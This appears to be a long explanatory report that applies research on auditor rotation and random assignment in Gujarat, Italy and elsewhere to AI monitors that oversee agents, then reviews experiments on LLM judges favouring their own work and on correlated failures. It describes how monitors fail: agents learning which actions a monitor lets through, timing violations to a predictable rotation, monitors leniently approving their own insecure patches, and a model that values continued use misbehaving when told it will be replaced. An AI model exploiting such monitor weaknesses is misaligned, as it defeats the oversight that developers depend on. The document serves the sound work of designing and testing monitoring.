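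The timing of the changes provides some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under that system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay had an effect, provided that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped. Late in the trial, audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not previously expected back-checks.

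The Gujarat experiment was too small to test every combination of safeguards, but an AI developer could run that test. Sixteen versions of a monitoring system could judge the same thousand logs, each with a different combination of safeguards, such as a warning about back-checks or training that rewards accuracy. The results would show which safeguards work alone and which work only in combination, though they would apply only to the model tested.

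### The limits of a three-year cap

Gujarat's old rules already required rotation. On paper, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off firms that filed false reports. Auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

The cap limited how long a plant could keep an auditor, but the plant still chose the replacement. A plant could therefore replace one lenient auditor with another, and the outgoing auditor could use its reputation for leniency to win work at a different plant. The cap may have helped somewhat, since there was no comparison group of plants without it, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent lenient auditing.

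A developer could make the same mistake by changing monitors every few months but letting the team that builds the agent pick each new one. Even if it intends no harm, that team has good reason to prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts, and each rotation gives it another chance to find a laxer one. Having someone outside the team choose would at least remove that chance.

Gujarat eventually stopped letting plants choose their auditors. According to J-PAL, software introduced across the state in March 2015 assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators can decide who audits a particular plant.

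### What a back-check needs

Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because pollution is measurable. A second sample of wastewater shows whether the first reading was plausible, and the random differences between samples average out. Checking an AI monitor's approval of a command requires judging whether the user authorised it, which no instrument can measure. If the second examiner is a copy of the monitor, their agreement shows only that the model is consistent. A useful back-check needs a person or a differently trained model, preferably with more time and information for each case than the monitor had.

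The back-checkers have to stay independent too. Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might weaken over time if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors. An AI developer could create a slower version of this problem by training the monitor on the back-checkers' decisions. The monitor would learn to agree with them even when they are wrong, so its measured error rate would fall further than its real one.

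### Random assignment in Italian towns

Italy has tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied the professional auditors who review Italian municipalities' budgets. Mayors used to choose them. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, Italy replaced this choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's three-year term expired, between 2012 and 2015. The expiry dates were unrelated to the towns' finances, so Vannutelli could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one.

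The draw cut many ties between auditors and mayors. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share reappointed fell from 57% to 1%. Towns with a drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax, apparently from owners whom mayors had allowed to underpay.

These outcomes measure the accuracy of auditors' reports less directly than the Gujarat readings do. Nobody re-examined the auditors' work, and Italian municipal auditors also advise towns on their budgets, so better advice might explain some of the improvement. The reform also ended reappointment almost completely, so the results reflect random assignment and rotation together.

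Vannutelli found some evidence of why the draw worked. In small towns, the improvement came largely from places where the draw selected someone new to municipal auditing. Towns above 5,000 inhabitants also improved, although they could receive only experienced auditors, so newcomers don't fully explain the effect. The effect was concentrated in towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. It was also larger where the mayor's last appointee had been in a first term and could still hope for a second, though Vannutelli treats this evidence as only suggestive.

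A random draw among copies of one model would reproduce very little of this, because it brings in no newcomers and every copy is equally distant from the agent. The draw can matter only if the pool contains models that really differ.

### Rotating the partner or the firm

Rotation has a longer history in financial auditing. A large company hires an audit firm, and one of the firm's partners leads the work. Under partner rotation, another partner from the same firm takes over after a fixed number of years. Under firm rotation, the company has to hire a different firm.

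Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, describes how rotation rules differ between jurisdictions. The United States has required audit partners to rotate since 1978, at first every seven years and, since a 2002 law, every five. Since June 2016, the European Union has required banks, insurers and listed companies to rotate both audit partners and audit firms, generally limiting firms to ten years and limiting partners to seven.

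Supporters of rotation expect a new auditor to notice things the previous one had stopped seeing or had taken on trust. They also expect the outgoing auditor to work harder in the final year, knowing that a successor will examine that year's work. Both effects should be stronger when the whole firm is replaced rather than just the partner, because a partner is freer to criticise a competitor than a colleague. The European Commission worried in 2010 that a new partner would be unlikely to criticise a predecessor at the same firm.

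Opponents of rotation argue that it loses the outgoing auditor's knowledge of the client, and that a new auditor may miss serious errors while learning the business. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, adds that frequent rotation may weaken the incentive to acquire such knowledge, since an auditor who must soon leave has little time to use it.

Partner rotation loses less knowledge than firm rotation because the rest of the team stays, but it still loses some. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* found that fees were higher and audit reports were issued later just after a change of partner. The effects returned with each new change, so a firm's long experience with a client did not fully make up for losing the person in charge.

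### Measuring the quality of a financial audit

Researchers who study financial audits rarely have anything like a back-check, so they judge the auditor indirectly from the client's published accounts. They usually measure abnormal accruals. Accruals are entries for income or costs that do not match the cash received or paid in that period, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Managers can overstate profits by estimating accruals optimistically. Researchers estimate each company's normal level of accruals from figures such as its sales, and treat the remainder as a sign of how much the auditor let pass.

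This measure is noisy. A company may have unusual accruals because it had an unusual year, and an honest company will look well audited even if the auditor did nothing. Other studies measure how quickly losses appear in the accounts, or use how strongly share prices react to reported profits to show whether investors believe them.

Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation. The findings favoured rotation in 43 studies, went against it in 41, were neutral in 33, and differed between partner and firm rotation in 11. The count gives poor and good studies equal weight, but the near-even split should discourage anyone from citing a single favourable result.

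Many of the studies did not observe mandatory rotation. Of the 80 that looked only at firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it, and many of these used how long the auditor had worked for the client as a substitute. But companies that keep an auditor for fifteen years differ from companies that change after three, and some change because the auditor was too strict. Countries that forced companies to change auditors therefore provide better evidence.

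### Results from countries that required rotation

Italy has required audit firm rotation since 1975. A firm could serve up to three consecutive three-year terms before the client had to replace it. Because the rule is so old, researchers mostly compare different points within the nine-year cycle rather than companies with and without rotation.

Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years. New auditors discounted their fees at first, but later charged abnormally high fees that more than made up for the discount. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2009), in *Auditor tenure and auditor change*, also found that quality tended to improve the longer an auditor stayed. Quality tended to rise after voluntary changes of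 auditor and fall after forced ones.

These results fit the argument about lost knowledge, but reappointment may also explain them. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, compared the three terms and found that auditors were most conservative in the last one, judging by abnormal accruals and how promptly losses appeared in the accounts. Investors also seemed to trust the accounts more in that period. In an article for Bocconi University, Zanella attributes the finding to the audit firm wanting the client to reappoint it during the first two terms, whereas after the third it has to leave whatever it reports.

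If audit quality improved only because auditors learned about the client, it should improve most in the early years and then level off. A further improvement in years seven to nine is more easily explained by auditors knowing they can't be renewed, although they may still be learning then. They might also do better work because a successor will soon inspect it, and the Italian comparison cannot separate these two effects. The comparison also depends on the assumption that more conservative accounts are better, but an auditor can be too cautious.

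South Korea comes closer to a before-and-after test. It introduced partner rotation in 2001, required firm rotation as well from 2006 to 2010, and then returned to partner rotation alone. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, compared companies before and after the 2006 rule, and forced changes with voluntary ones. Abnormal accruals showed no significant improvement where companies had to change firms. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, also concluded that the policy did not have the desired effect. Accounts looked better after longer relationships, and after moves from a smaller firm to one of the Big Four, the largest international audit firms. The last result suggests that the successor's skill matters more than the change itself.

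Spain never enforced its mandatory firm rotation rule before abolishing it, according to *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*, in which Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues examined parliamentary hearings, newspapers and other documents. Spain is often cited as a country that tried rotation and gave up on it, but its experience with that rule is not evidence of whether rotation works. Under the newer EU rules, Spanish companies do have to change firms. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* found many more changes of audit firm and large discounts from the incoming firms, while companies spent less on other services from their auditors. This lower spending may help independence, because an auditor who also sells consulting risks losing that work by annoying the client. But the study measured fees, not audit quality, and Florio found no study up to 2022 that examined the new rules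 across several EU countries.

China requires all listed companies to rotate audit partners, but only financial institutions and state-owned enterprises to rotate audit firms. Researchers there have mostly studied partner rotation, and Florio found no study of the firm rotation rule. In Taiwan, Chi, Huang and colleagues (2009) found no evidence that mandatory partner rotation improved audits, as measured by abnormal accruals and share price reactions.

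Forced rotation may even help a company that wants a lenient auditor. A company that drops its auditor after a disagreement normally attracts suspicion. *The Effects of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Mandatory Audit Firm Retention*, a dissertation on South Korea, discusses the argument that a rotation rule hides such motives, because every change looks like compliance with the law. The problem of companies seeking lenient auditors also arose in Gujarat, where record-keeping was much worse.

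### Why the United States declined, and joint audits

The United States considered mandatory rotation of audit firms after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Three former chairmen of the securities regulator testified in favour of it, but Congress left it out of the 2002 reform. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, concluded that mandatory rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve independence and audit quality. It cited the cost of changing firms and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge, and suggested waiting to see how the other reforms worked.

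The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, reopened the question of mandatory firm rotation in 2011. It received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed, and never made a formal proposal. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would bar the board from requiring rotation. Supporters of the bill argued that changing firms would be expensive, disruptive and hard to arrange with so few large audit firms. The decision not to require rotation was mostly a judgement about cost, since nobody had shown that long relationships between auditors and clients were harmless.

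In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, review each other's parts and sign one report. A company can then replace one firm while the other stays, which preserves some of the knowledge gained in earlier audits. France has required joint audits for decades. Coordination takes extra time, and outsiders may never learn that the firms disagreed, because they agree on a single report. Two AI monitors that discuss a case before giving one verdict would have the same weakness. A developer who wants to know how often they disagree should record each verdict before either monitor sees the other's.

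### What rotation could do for a model

The closest AI counterpart to partner rotation is replacing a monitor with another copy of the same model, or with a newer version from the same developer. Switching to a monitor from a different model family is closer to firm rotation. A copy has the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds), so it is far more similar to the monitor it replaces than one audit partner is to another.

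Rotation interrupts the trust an auditor builds through familiarity with a client. A monitor without memory never builds this trust. If a monitor's notes on an agent make it more trusting, the developer can delete the notes without replacing the model. Replacing the model but keeping the notes would be worse, because the new model would read in them that the agent is reliable.

The Italian auditors seem to have become stricter once they could no longer win another term. A model would respond the same way only if it valued its own continued use, knew its term was ending, and expected that its verdicts no longer affected its prospects. It would not need memory for this, since a developer could put the information in its instructions. But if its successor has the same weights, the model may not regard the change as an ending. If it does value continued use, telling it that it is about to be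 replaced could also give it a new reason to behave badly.

A monitor's instructions or training could also indicate that a successor model will re-examine its approvals. This warning is credible only if the successor might disagree with the monitor. A copy of the monitor probably wouldn't, so a model with different training makes the warning more credible. Its review of old cases is useful even if the warning doesn't affect the first monitor, because it can find bad approvals that the developer would otherwise have missed.

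A different model may bring a new method and find what its predecessor missed. A copy of the old monitor cannot bring a new method. It may occasionally give a different verdict because models' outputs are partly random, but the developer can get that variation more easily by running the old monitor twice. New instructions may also change how a monitor examines a case, without requiring a new model.

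Switching to a monitor with different weights also helps when the agent has adapted to its current one. An agent can learn, deliberately or through training, which actions a monitor lets through, much as clients of human auditors can adapt to routine checks. Some of that knowledge will be useless against a monitor with different weights, but all of it will still work against a copy of the original.

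Rotation's main drawback, the loss of knowledge about the client, is much smaller for models. An audit firm cannot quickly transfer years of experience with a client, but a developer can copy a monitor's notes and instructions in seconds. The developer still has to test the new model before relying on it, and the model may raise alarms at different points and need new thresholds. Copied notes can also preserve the familiarity that rotation is meant to remove. A note that "this agent always deletes its temporary files" explains a common command, but it also encourages the next monitor to approve a deletion without checking it closely. Notes about how a system works are safer to pass on than opinions about how far to trust it.

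Before paying to replace a monitor, a developer can test the outgoing and incoming monitors on the same few thousand old cases, including some known violations. If both miss the same violations, the change will achieve very little. An audit firm could never afford such a test, since it would mean auditing the same company twice.

Developers also don't have to wait years between changes of monitor. Suppose monitor A always misses one kind of violation and monitor B always catches it. If the developer uses A for three months and then switches to B, the agent can repeat the violation undetected until the switch. If the developer instead picks one of the two at random for every case, each violation has an even chance of reaching B, and the chance that five violations all escape is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Random selection costs no more than the three-month schedule if both monitors cost the same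 to run. A single disastrous action would still escape half the time, so it is worth paying to run both monitors on the most dangerous commands.

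## Experiments on models that judge their own work and on hiding authorship

A monitor that starts every case without memory cannot grow familiar with the agent it checks, but coding agents often review their own work in the same conversation that produced it. For example, a programmer asks an agent for a patch (a proposed change to existing code) and then asks in the next message whether it is safe to merge. The patch is in the model's own earlier reply, so the model can see that it wrote the patch. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested whether this makes the model more lenient.

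### The same action in different places

Khullar and colleagues studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline, the user showed the model an action in a new conversation, usually without saying who had produced it. In the previous-turn format, the action was in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The researchers compared ratings of the same action across formats, so the quality of the work cannot explain a difference in ratings.

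Some of the actions were patches for real problems in open-source software, and automated tests could check these patches. Others were patches with security holes. To get these, the researchers added code comments that encouraged unsafe changes and kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments. The models also rated actions on a computer, such as responding to a scam email or forwarding a confidential document.

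For the patches with automated tests, the main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where the monitor rated the patch in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Given a working patch and a failing one, the monitor therefore ranked them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in the baseline, compared with 8 and 11 times in the other two conditions. Most of the drop came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. These figures seem to come from a single pairing of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4,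 and the drop may be larger or smaller for other models.

The bias also changed decisions, making a monitor in one setting five times as likely to approve a patch with a planted security hole. That could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, which would be very different problems for a developer. Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals towards strictness were five to ten times rarer.

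All the models showed the bias in at least some of the tests. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before answering did not consistently reduce it.

### Stating who wrote the code

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch was not enough to make it much more lenient. They showed models identical insecure patches in new conversations, and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 across these conditions. The ratings shifted much more when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn.

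The simplest test of independence, changing the name on a log to see whether the verdict changes, would therefore have missed most of this bias. A developer has to test the monitor in the same conversation format it will be used in.

Nobody has established the cause. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias, in which people keep supporting a course of action because they started it. They also point out that developers train models to behave coherently. A model that has just presented a patch as a good solution may therefore tend to stay consistent with that judgment rather than call the patch dangerous.

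Because of this leniency, models that almost certainly have no hidden aims give the same approvals that colluding models would. A developer who finds a monitor approving its own bad actions should check the conversation format before concluding that the model is scheming. Good evidence that a model isn't scheming also doesn't show that it judges its own work fairly.

### Why fixed examples make these monitors look better

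Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. To see how well this works, Khullar and colleagues put another model's code into the monitor's earlier turn, as if the monitor had written it. The monitor's AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, and fell only when the monitor rated code it had generated itself.

Suppose a developer blocks every patch that the monitor rates below 6. In testing, the monitor gives a broken patch from another model a 4, and the patch is blocked. In use, the monitor gives an equally broken patch of its own a 7, and the patch goes through. The developer could not have predicted this from the test results, because the fixed examples did not include the monitor's own mistakes.

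Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. In the scam email scenarios, ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions they rated. Results varied widely on essays that the models had not written. When the conversation implied that the essay was the model's own, Claude 3.5 Haiku became 0.74 points more lenient on average and Gemma 3 27B became 2.42 points stricter. A developer who relied on the essays would have learned very little about how either model treats its own code.

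The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the verdict there. This takes somewhat more computation, because a follow-up question can reuse the work done earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, which reads a stripped-down record of the session, should avoid most of the problem. However, Khullar and colleagues used short conversations, so the size of the bias after an agent has worked for hours is still uncertain.

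### Self-preference and hard questions

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over the outputs of others. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model two answers, one of which is its own, and asking which is better. To test for self-attribution bias, researchers use only one action and change how they present it.

Self-preference is harder to measure because a model may be right to prefer its own answer. If a strong model picks its own essay over a weak model's nine times in ten, it may be a good judge. Researchers therefore focus on cases where the other answer is known to be better, such as a maths problem that the judge got wrong and the other model got right. Even then, judges often choose their own answers.

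*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this method. The method selects questions that the judge has already answered wrongly, and a judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. Its vote may then be close to random, and a random vote would favour the judge's own wrong answer half the time.

Their baseline replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. Suppose a judge answers 12 to a problem whose correct answer is 15. When it sees both, it votes for 12 half the time, which looks like strong self-preference. The researchers then show it the same correct answer next to another model's wrong answer, perhaps 14. If the judge votes for 14 in 45% of trials, authorship can explain only the remaining 5 points. The measure is

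self-preference = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer).

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the experiments of four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons in total. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as summarising news, they used other models' votes to decide which answer was worse. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. Results varied greatly between judges.

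| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference after the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Programming | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
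| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries about half the time and other models' worse summaries even more often. By contrast, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers to knowledge questions 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. The bias that remained was strongest in the Qwen2.5 family, in larger models and on the knowledge questions.

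A substitute answer might contain a more obvious error than the judge's own answer, which would exaggerate self-preference, or a subtler one, which would hide it. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. A bigger limitation is that most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier. Since the remaining bias grew with model size, stronger current models could be more biased.

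The distinction matters when choosing a monitor, because a weakness on hard cases calls for a more capable monitor rather than hiding the author.

### Grading against a checklist

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports stronger evidence of self-preference. In rubric-based grading, the judge answers a yes-or-no question about each item on a list, such as whether a text avoids commas. This is closer to a monitor's work than choosing between two essays. Twelve models judged both instruction-following and programming, where software could check every item.

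The researchers measured how often each judge passed items that an output had actually failed. They divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models. For example, a judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On instruction-following, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

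GPT-5's ratio is large partly because the rate in the denominator is very small. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming items correctly, so it rarely passed another model's failing code. Even so, a monitor that catches nearly all of other models' bugs but misses its own far more often is a poor choice for reviewing its own code.

Models that write better code may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them and recalculated the ratio within each group. If difficulty alone explained the ratios, they would have fallen to about 1. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and the fourth seems to have contained no relevant cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.8, while Qwen3 235B showed no consistent bias.

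This control compares programs that are equally hard for the average judge, but not necessarily for the judge being tested. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when it writes a program, it will probably do the same when it grades the program, which will then look correct. Its high ratio may therefore reflect both favouritism and repetition of its own errors. Roytburg and colleagues handle this better by comparing only questions that the judge itself got wrong.

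A judge's bias toward its own answers can still change a ranking when no software can check those answers. On a test of medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama 4 judges tended to grade their own answers more strictly than other models' answers. The bias was measured against a majority vote of five models, which is a weaker standard than a software check. Judges favoured themselves more on items about communication and emergency referrals than on items about accuracy.

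Self-preference was also much worse when a judge had to choose between two outputs than when it answered yes-or-no questions. This is a reason to ask a monitor whether the agent deleted a file that the user never mentioned, rather than which of two plans seems more responsible. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias further but did not eliminate it.

### Three meanings of blind assignment

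A developer who promises "blind" monitoring might mean hiding the author's name, starting the monitor in a new conversation, or assigning cases to monitors at random. Each can be done without the others. For example, a monitor could be given a randomly assigned case in a new conversation, with the case still labeled "written by Claude".

The best evidence supports starting a new conversation. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, this kept the AUROC at 0.99 rather than 0.89 or 0.92. Stating or hiding the author's name mattered far less with insecure code.

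Random allocation stops clients, or the team that builds an agent, from choosing who checks them, but it hides nothing about the case itself. It cannot correct a bias that every monitor in the pool has towards its own earlier turns. The experiments on authorship provide no evidence about random allocation, because the researchers decided which cases each model would judge.

### Hiding the author's name

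Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how authorship labels affect the ratings given by ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 sentences from the same list of 200 as ingredients for a story, and all ten then rated the choices from 1 to 7. No model wrote any text, so the judges could not recognise a writing style.

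With the author hidden, the judges' average preference for their own choices was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. This figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. With them included, it was 0.18 points. Before the adjustment, several judges seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own choices 1.09 points higher than those of other models, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices highly.

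The researchers then labelled each set of ingredients as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the label attributed it to the judge. Whether the judge had actually selected the set made almost no difference. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own, though in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings for sets labelled as another model's.

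This result is closer than it seems to the finding that stated authorship barely affects ratings of insecure code. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. A label may also matter more for questions of taste than for security flaws. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, a label attributing the proposal to the judge raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the feasibility score.

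When judges see real model names, the models' reputations can also affect their judgements. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing. Without labels, Gemini preferred its own work 45.3% of the time. With correct labels, this fell to 11.3%, and Claude never preferred the work labelled as Gemini's. The labels reduced Gemini's preference for its own work instead of increasing it, perhaps because the model had learned an unfavourable view of Gemini from its training data.

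In *Same Text, Different Filename*, the economist Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing in four of his own documents, varying only the filename, such as "Document_from_Claude". Across 10,944 ratings, naming an AI model as the source typically moved the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. None of the models had a large preference for its own family. Compared with the names of rival models, a model's own name raised the score by 0.05 points for Gemini 4 Argon, and lowered it by 0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

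The shifts on single documents were much larger than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher and a book extract 0.56 points lower when the filename mentioned Claude instead of a rival. A monitor with the same pattern would look unbiased on average but still decide some borderline cases by the name on the file. Popov also found that the effect depended on how the model received the text. The advantage of Claude's name disappeared when he ran the exam answer through a different interface, and the name became a disadvantage when he uploaded the answer as a file.

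Names also influence human reviewers. Popov cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), in which referees rated the same economics paper as more novel, relevant and clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. This resembles Gemini's reputation problem more than self-preference, since the referees had not written the paper. Hiding names is a sensible precaution against the influence of reputation in both cases.

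A developer who measures how an author's name affects a monitor also needs a control for the added words. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that models judging code often change their decisions when only one detail of the presentation changes. If a monitor becomes stricter after a developer adds an author's name, the developer should also try an invented name. A similar change would mean that the monitor is reacting to the presence of any name.

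### Disguising the author's style

A monitor may recognise its own unsigned work from its wording or code structure. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this. Their judges had to pick the correct one of two answers to a question about a long text, each with a short explanation. In the cases that mattered, the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

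When a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, judges chose the correct answer somewhat more often. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small, from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2, and by about three points for two other models. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The swaps had less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers, which suggests that they worked partly by making the judge's own text harder to recognise.

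But the disguise did little to hide authorship. Kimi K2 still identified its own answers 65.9% of the time, down from 67.0%. When Mahbub and Feng also included cases where the judge's own answer was the correct one, six of the nine judges were more accurate overall with the disguise and three were less accurate.

They then tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own words. Both answers now had the judge's style, so style could no longer reveal the author. The judges nevertheless became better at identifying their own answers and favoured them more. The answers still differed in content, so a judge could find its own by looking for the one it agreed with.

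Disguising an answer's style does not fix shared error, because removing that agreement would require changing what the answer says. The reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues also included this reading test. After they applied their baseline, two of the three judges they examined showed no self-preference. Much of what looked like a preference for a familiar style may therefore have come from difficulty with the questions.

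Restyling code gave larger but less certain improvements. Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite the judge's faulty program in a different style without changing its behaviour. Against programs by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%. Those percentages would fit 5 and 12 correct verdicts out of 22, so a few cases could change the result considerably. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy did not change against three of the six other models. A developer who restyles code before monitoring also has to make sure that the rewriting doesn't remove or add a vulnerability.

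### Hiding who said what in a debate

Developers sometimes have several models discuss a question before settling on an answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which each model saw its own previous answer and another model's answer, with labels showing which was which. They compared how often a model switched to the other model's answer with how often it kept its own when the two differed.

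On questions about professional medicine, Qwen2.5 32B switched to its partner's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 60.8 points. When the researchers removed the authorship labels, it chose its partner's answer 51.2% of the time and its own 48.8%, which reduced the gap to 2.4 points. The labels had made the model defer to its partner. Across five models and four sets of questions, labels increased deference in 18 of 20 combinations and increased stubbornness in the other two.

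The near-zero gap without labels is largely to be expected, because the debaters were copies of one model and little else made either answer more attractive on average. The finding that labels did harm is more useful. Without them, Qwen2.5 32B abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 64.3% less often, while it corrected its own mistakes only 14.9% less often.

Deference of this kind could affect two monitors that share their verdicts. A monitor that has correctly flagged a command may withdraw the flag after reading that the other monitor cleared it. Removing the names from the verdicts would help. The bias does not always favour a model's own work, since these debaters mostly gave their own answers too little weight.

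### Changing the model's internal activations

A developer can also try to change how the model responds to authorship instead of hiding the author. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They derived a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations in biased and unbiased verdicts, then added it to the activations while the model was judging.

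Llama 3.1 8B judged its own news summaries against those of GPT-3.5, and three other models voted on which summary was better. The researchers tested Llama with and without labels showing which summary was its own. In three of the four combinations of label and method, steering reversed 97% of the verdicts in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary.

The same three settings also reversed between 47% and 93% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. A judge that almost always switches to the other summary has become biased against its own, and a monitor with this bias could raise many false alarms about good work.

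Fine-tuning (further training on examples of good verdicts) had a smaller effect but was safer. It corrected 49% of the unjustified preferences and overturned 11% of the justified ones. Adding a warning about self-preference to the judge's instructions corrected none of the unjustified preferences, so a developer should not rely on telling a monitor to be fair.

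## Experiments on monitors from different model families

Telling a model to judge its own work fairly does little, so a developer may prefer another company's model as the monitor. The log contains none of that model's own work for it to favour, and its different training may lead it to make different mistakes. The different training helps less the more often models from different families get the same cases wrong.

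### Separately written programs

Software engineers tried a similar safeguard long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that separate teams make different mistakes. It used to be expensive, but AI has made code so cheap to produce that people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

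Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

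The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 that Knight and Leveson's formula implies for independent failures. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. Chance alone would have produced about two joint failures, but there were 325. The correlation between their failures was only 0.22. When errors are rare, even a modest correlation can make joint failure 150 times as likely as it would be by chance.

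About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that debugging removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Either explanation could also apply to AI models, since different developers train and test their models on similar tasks.

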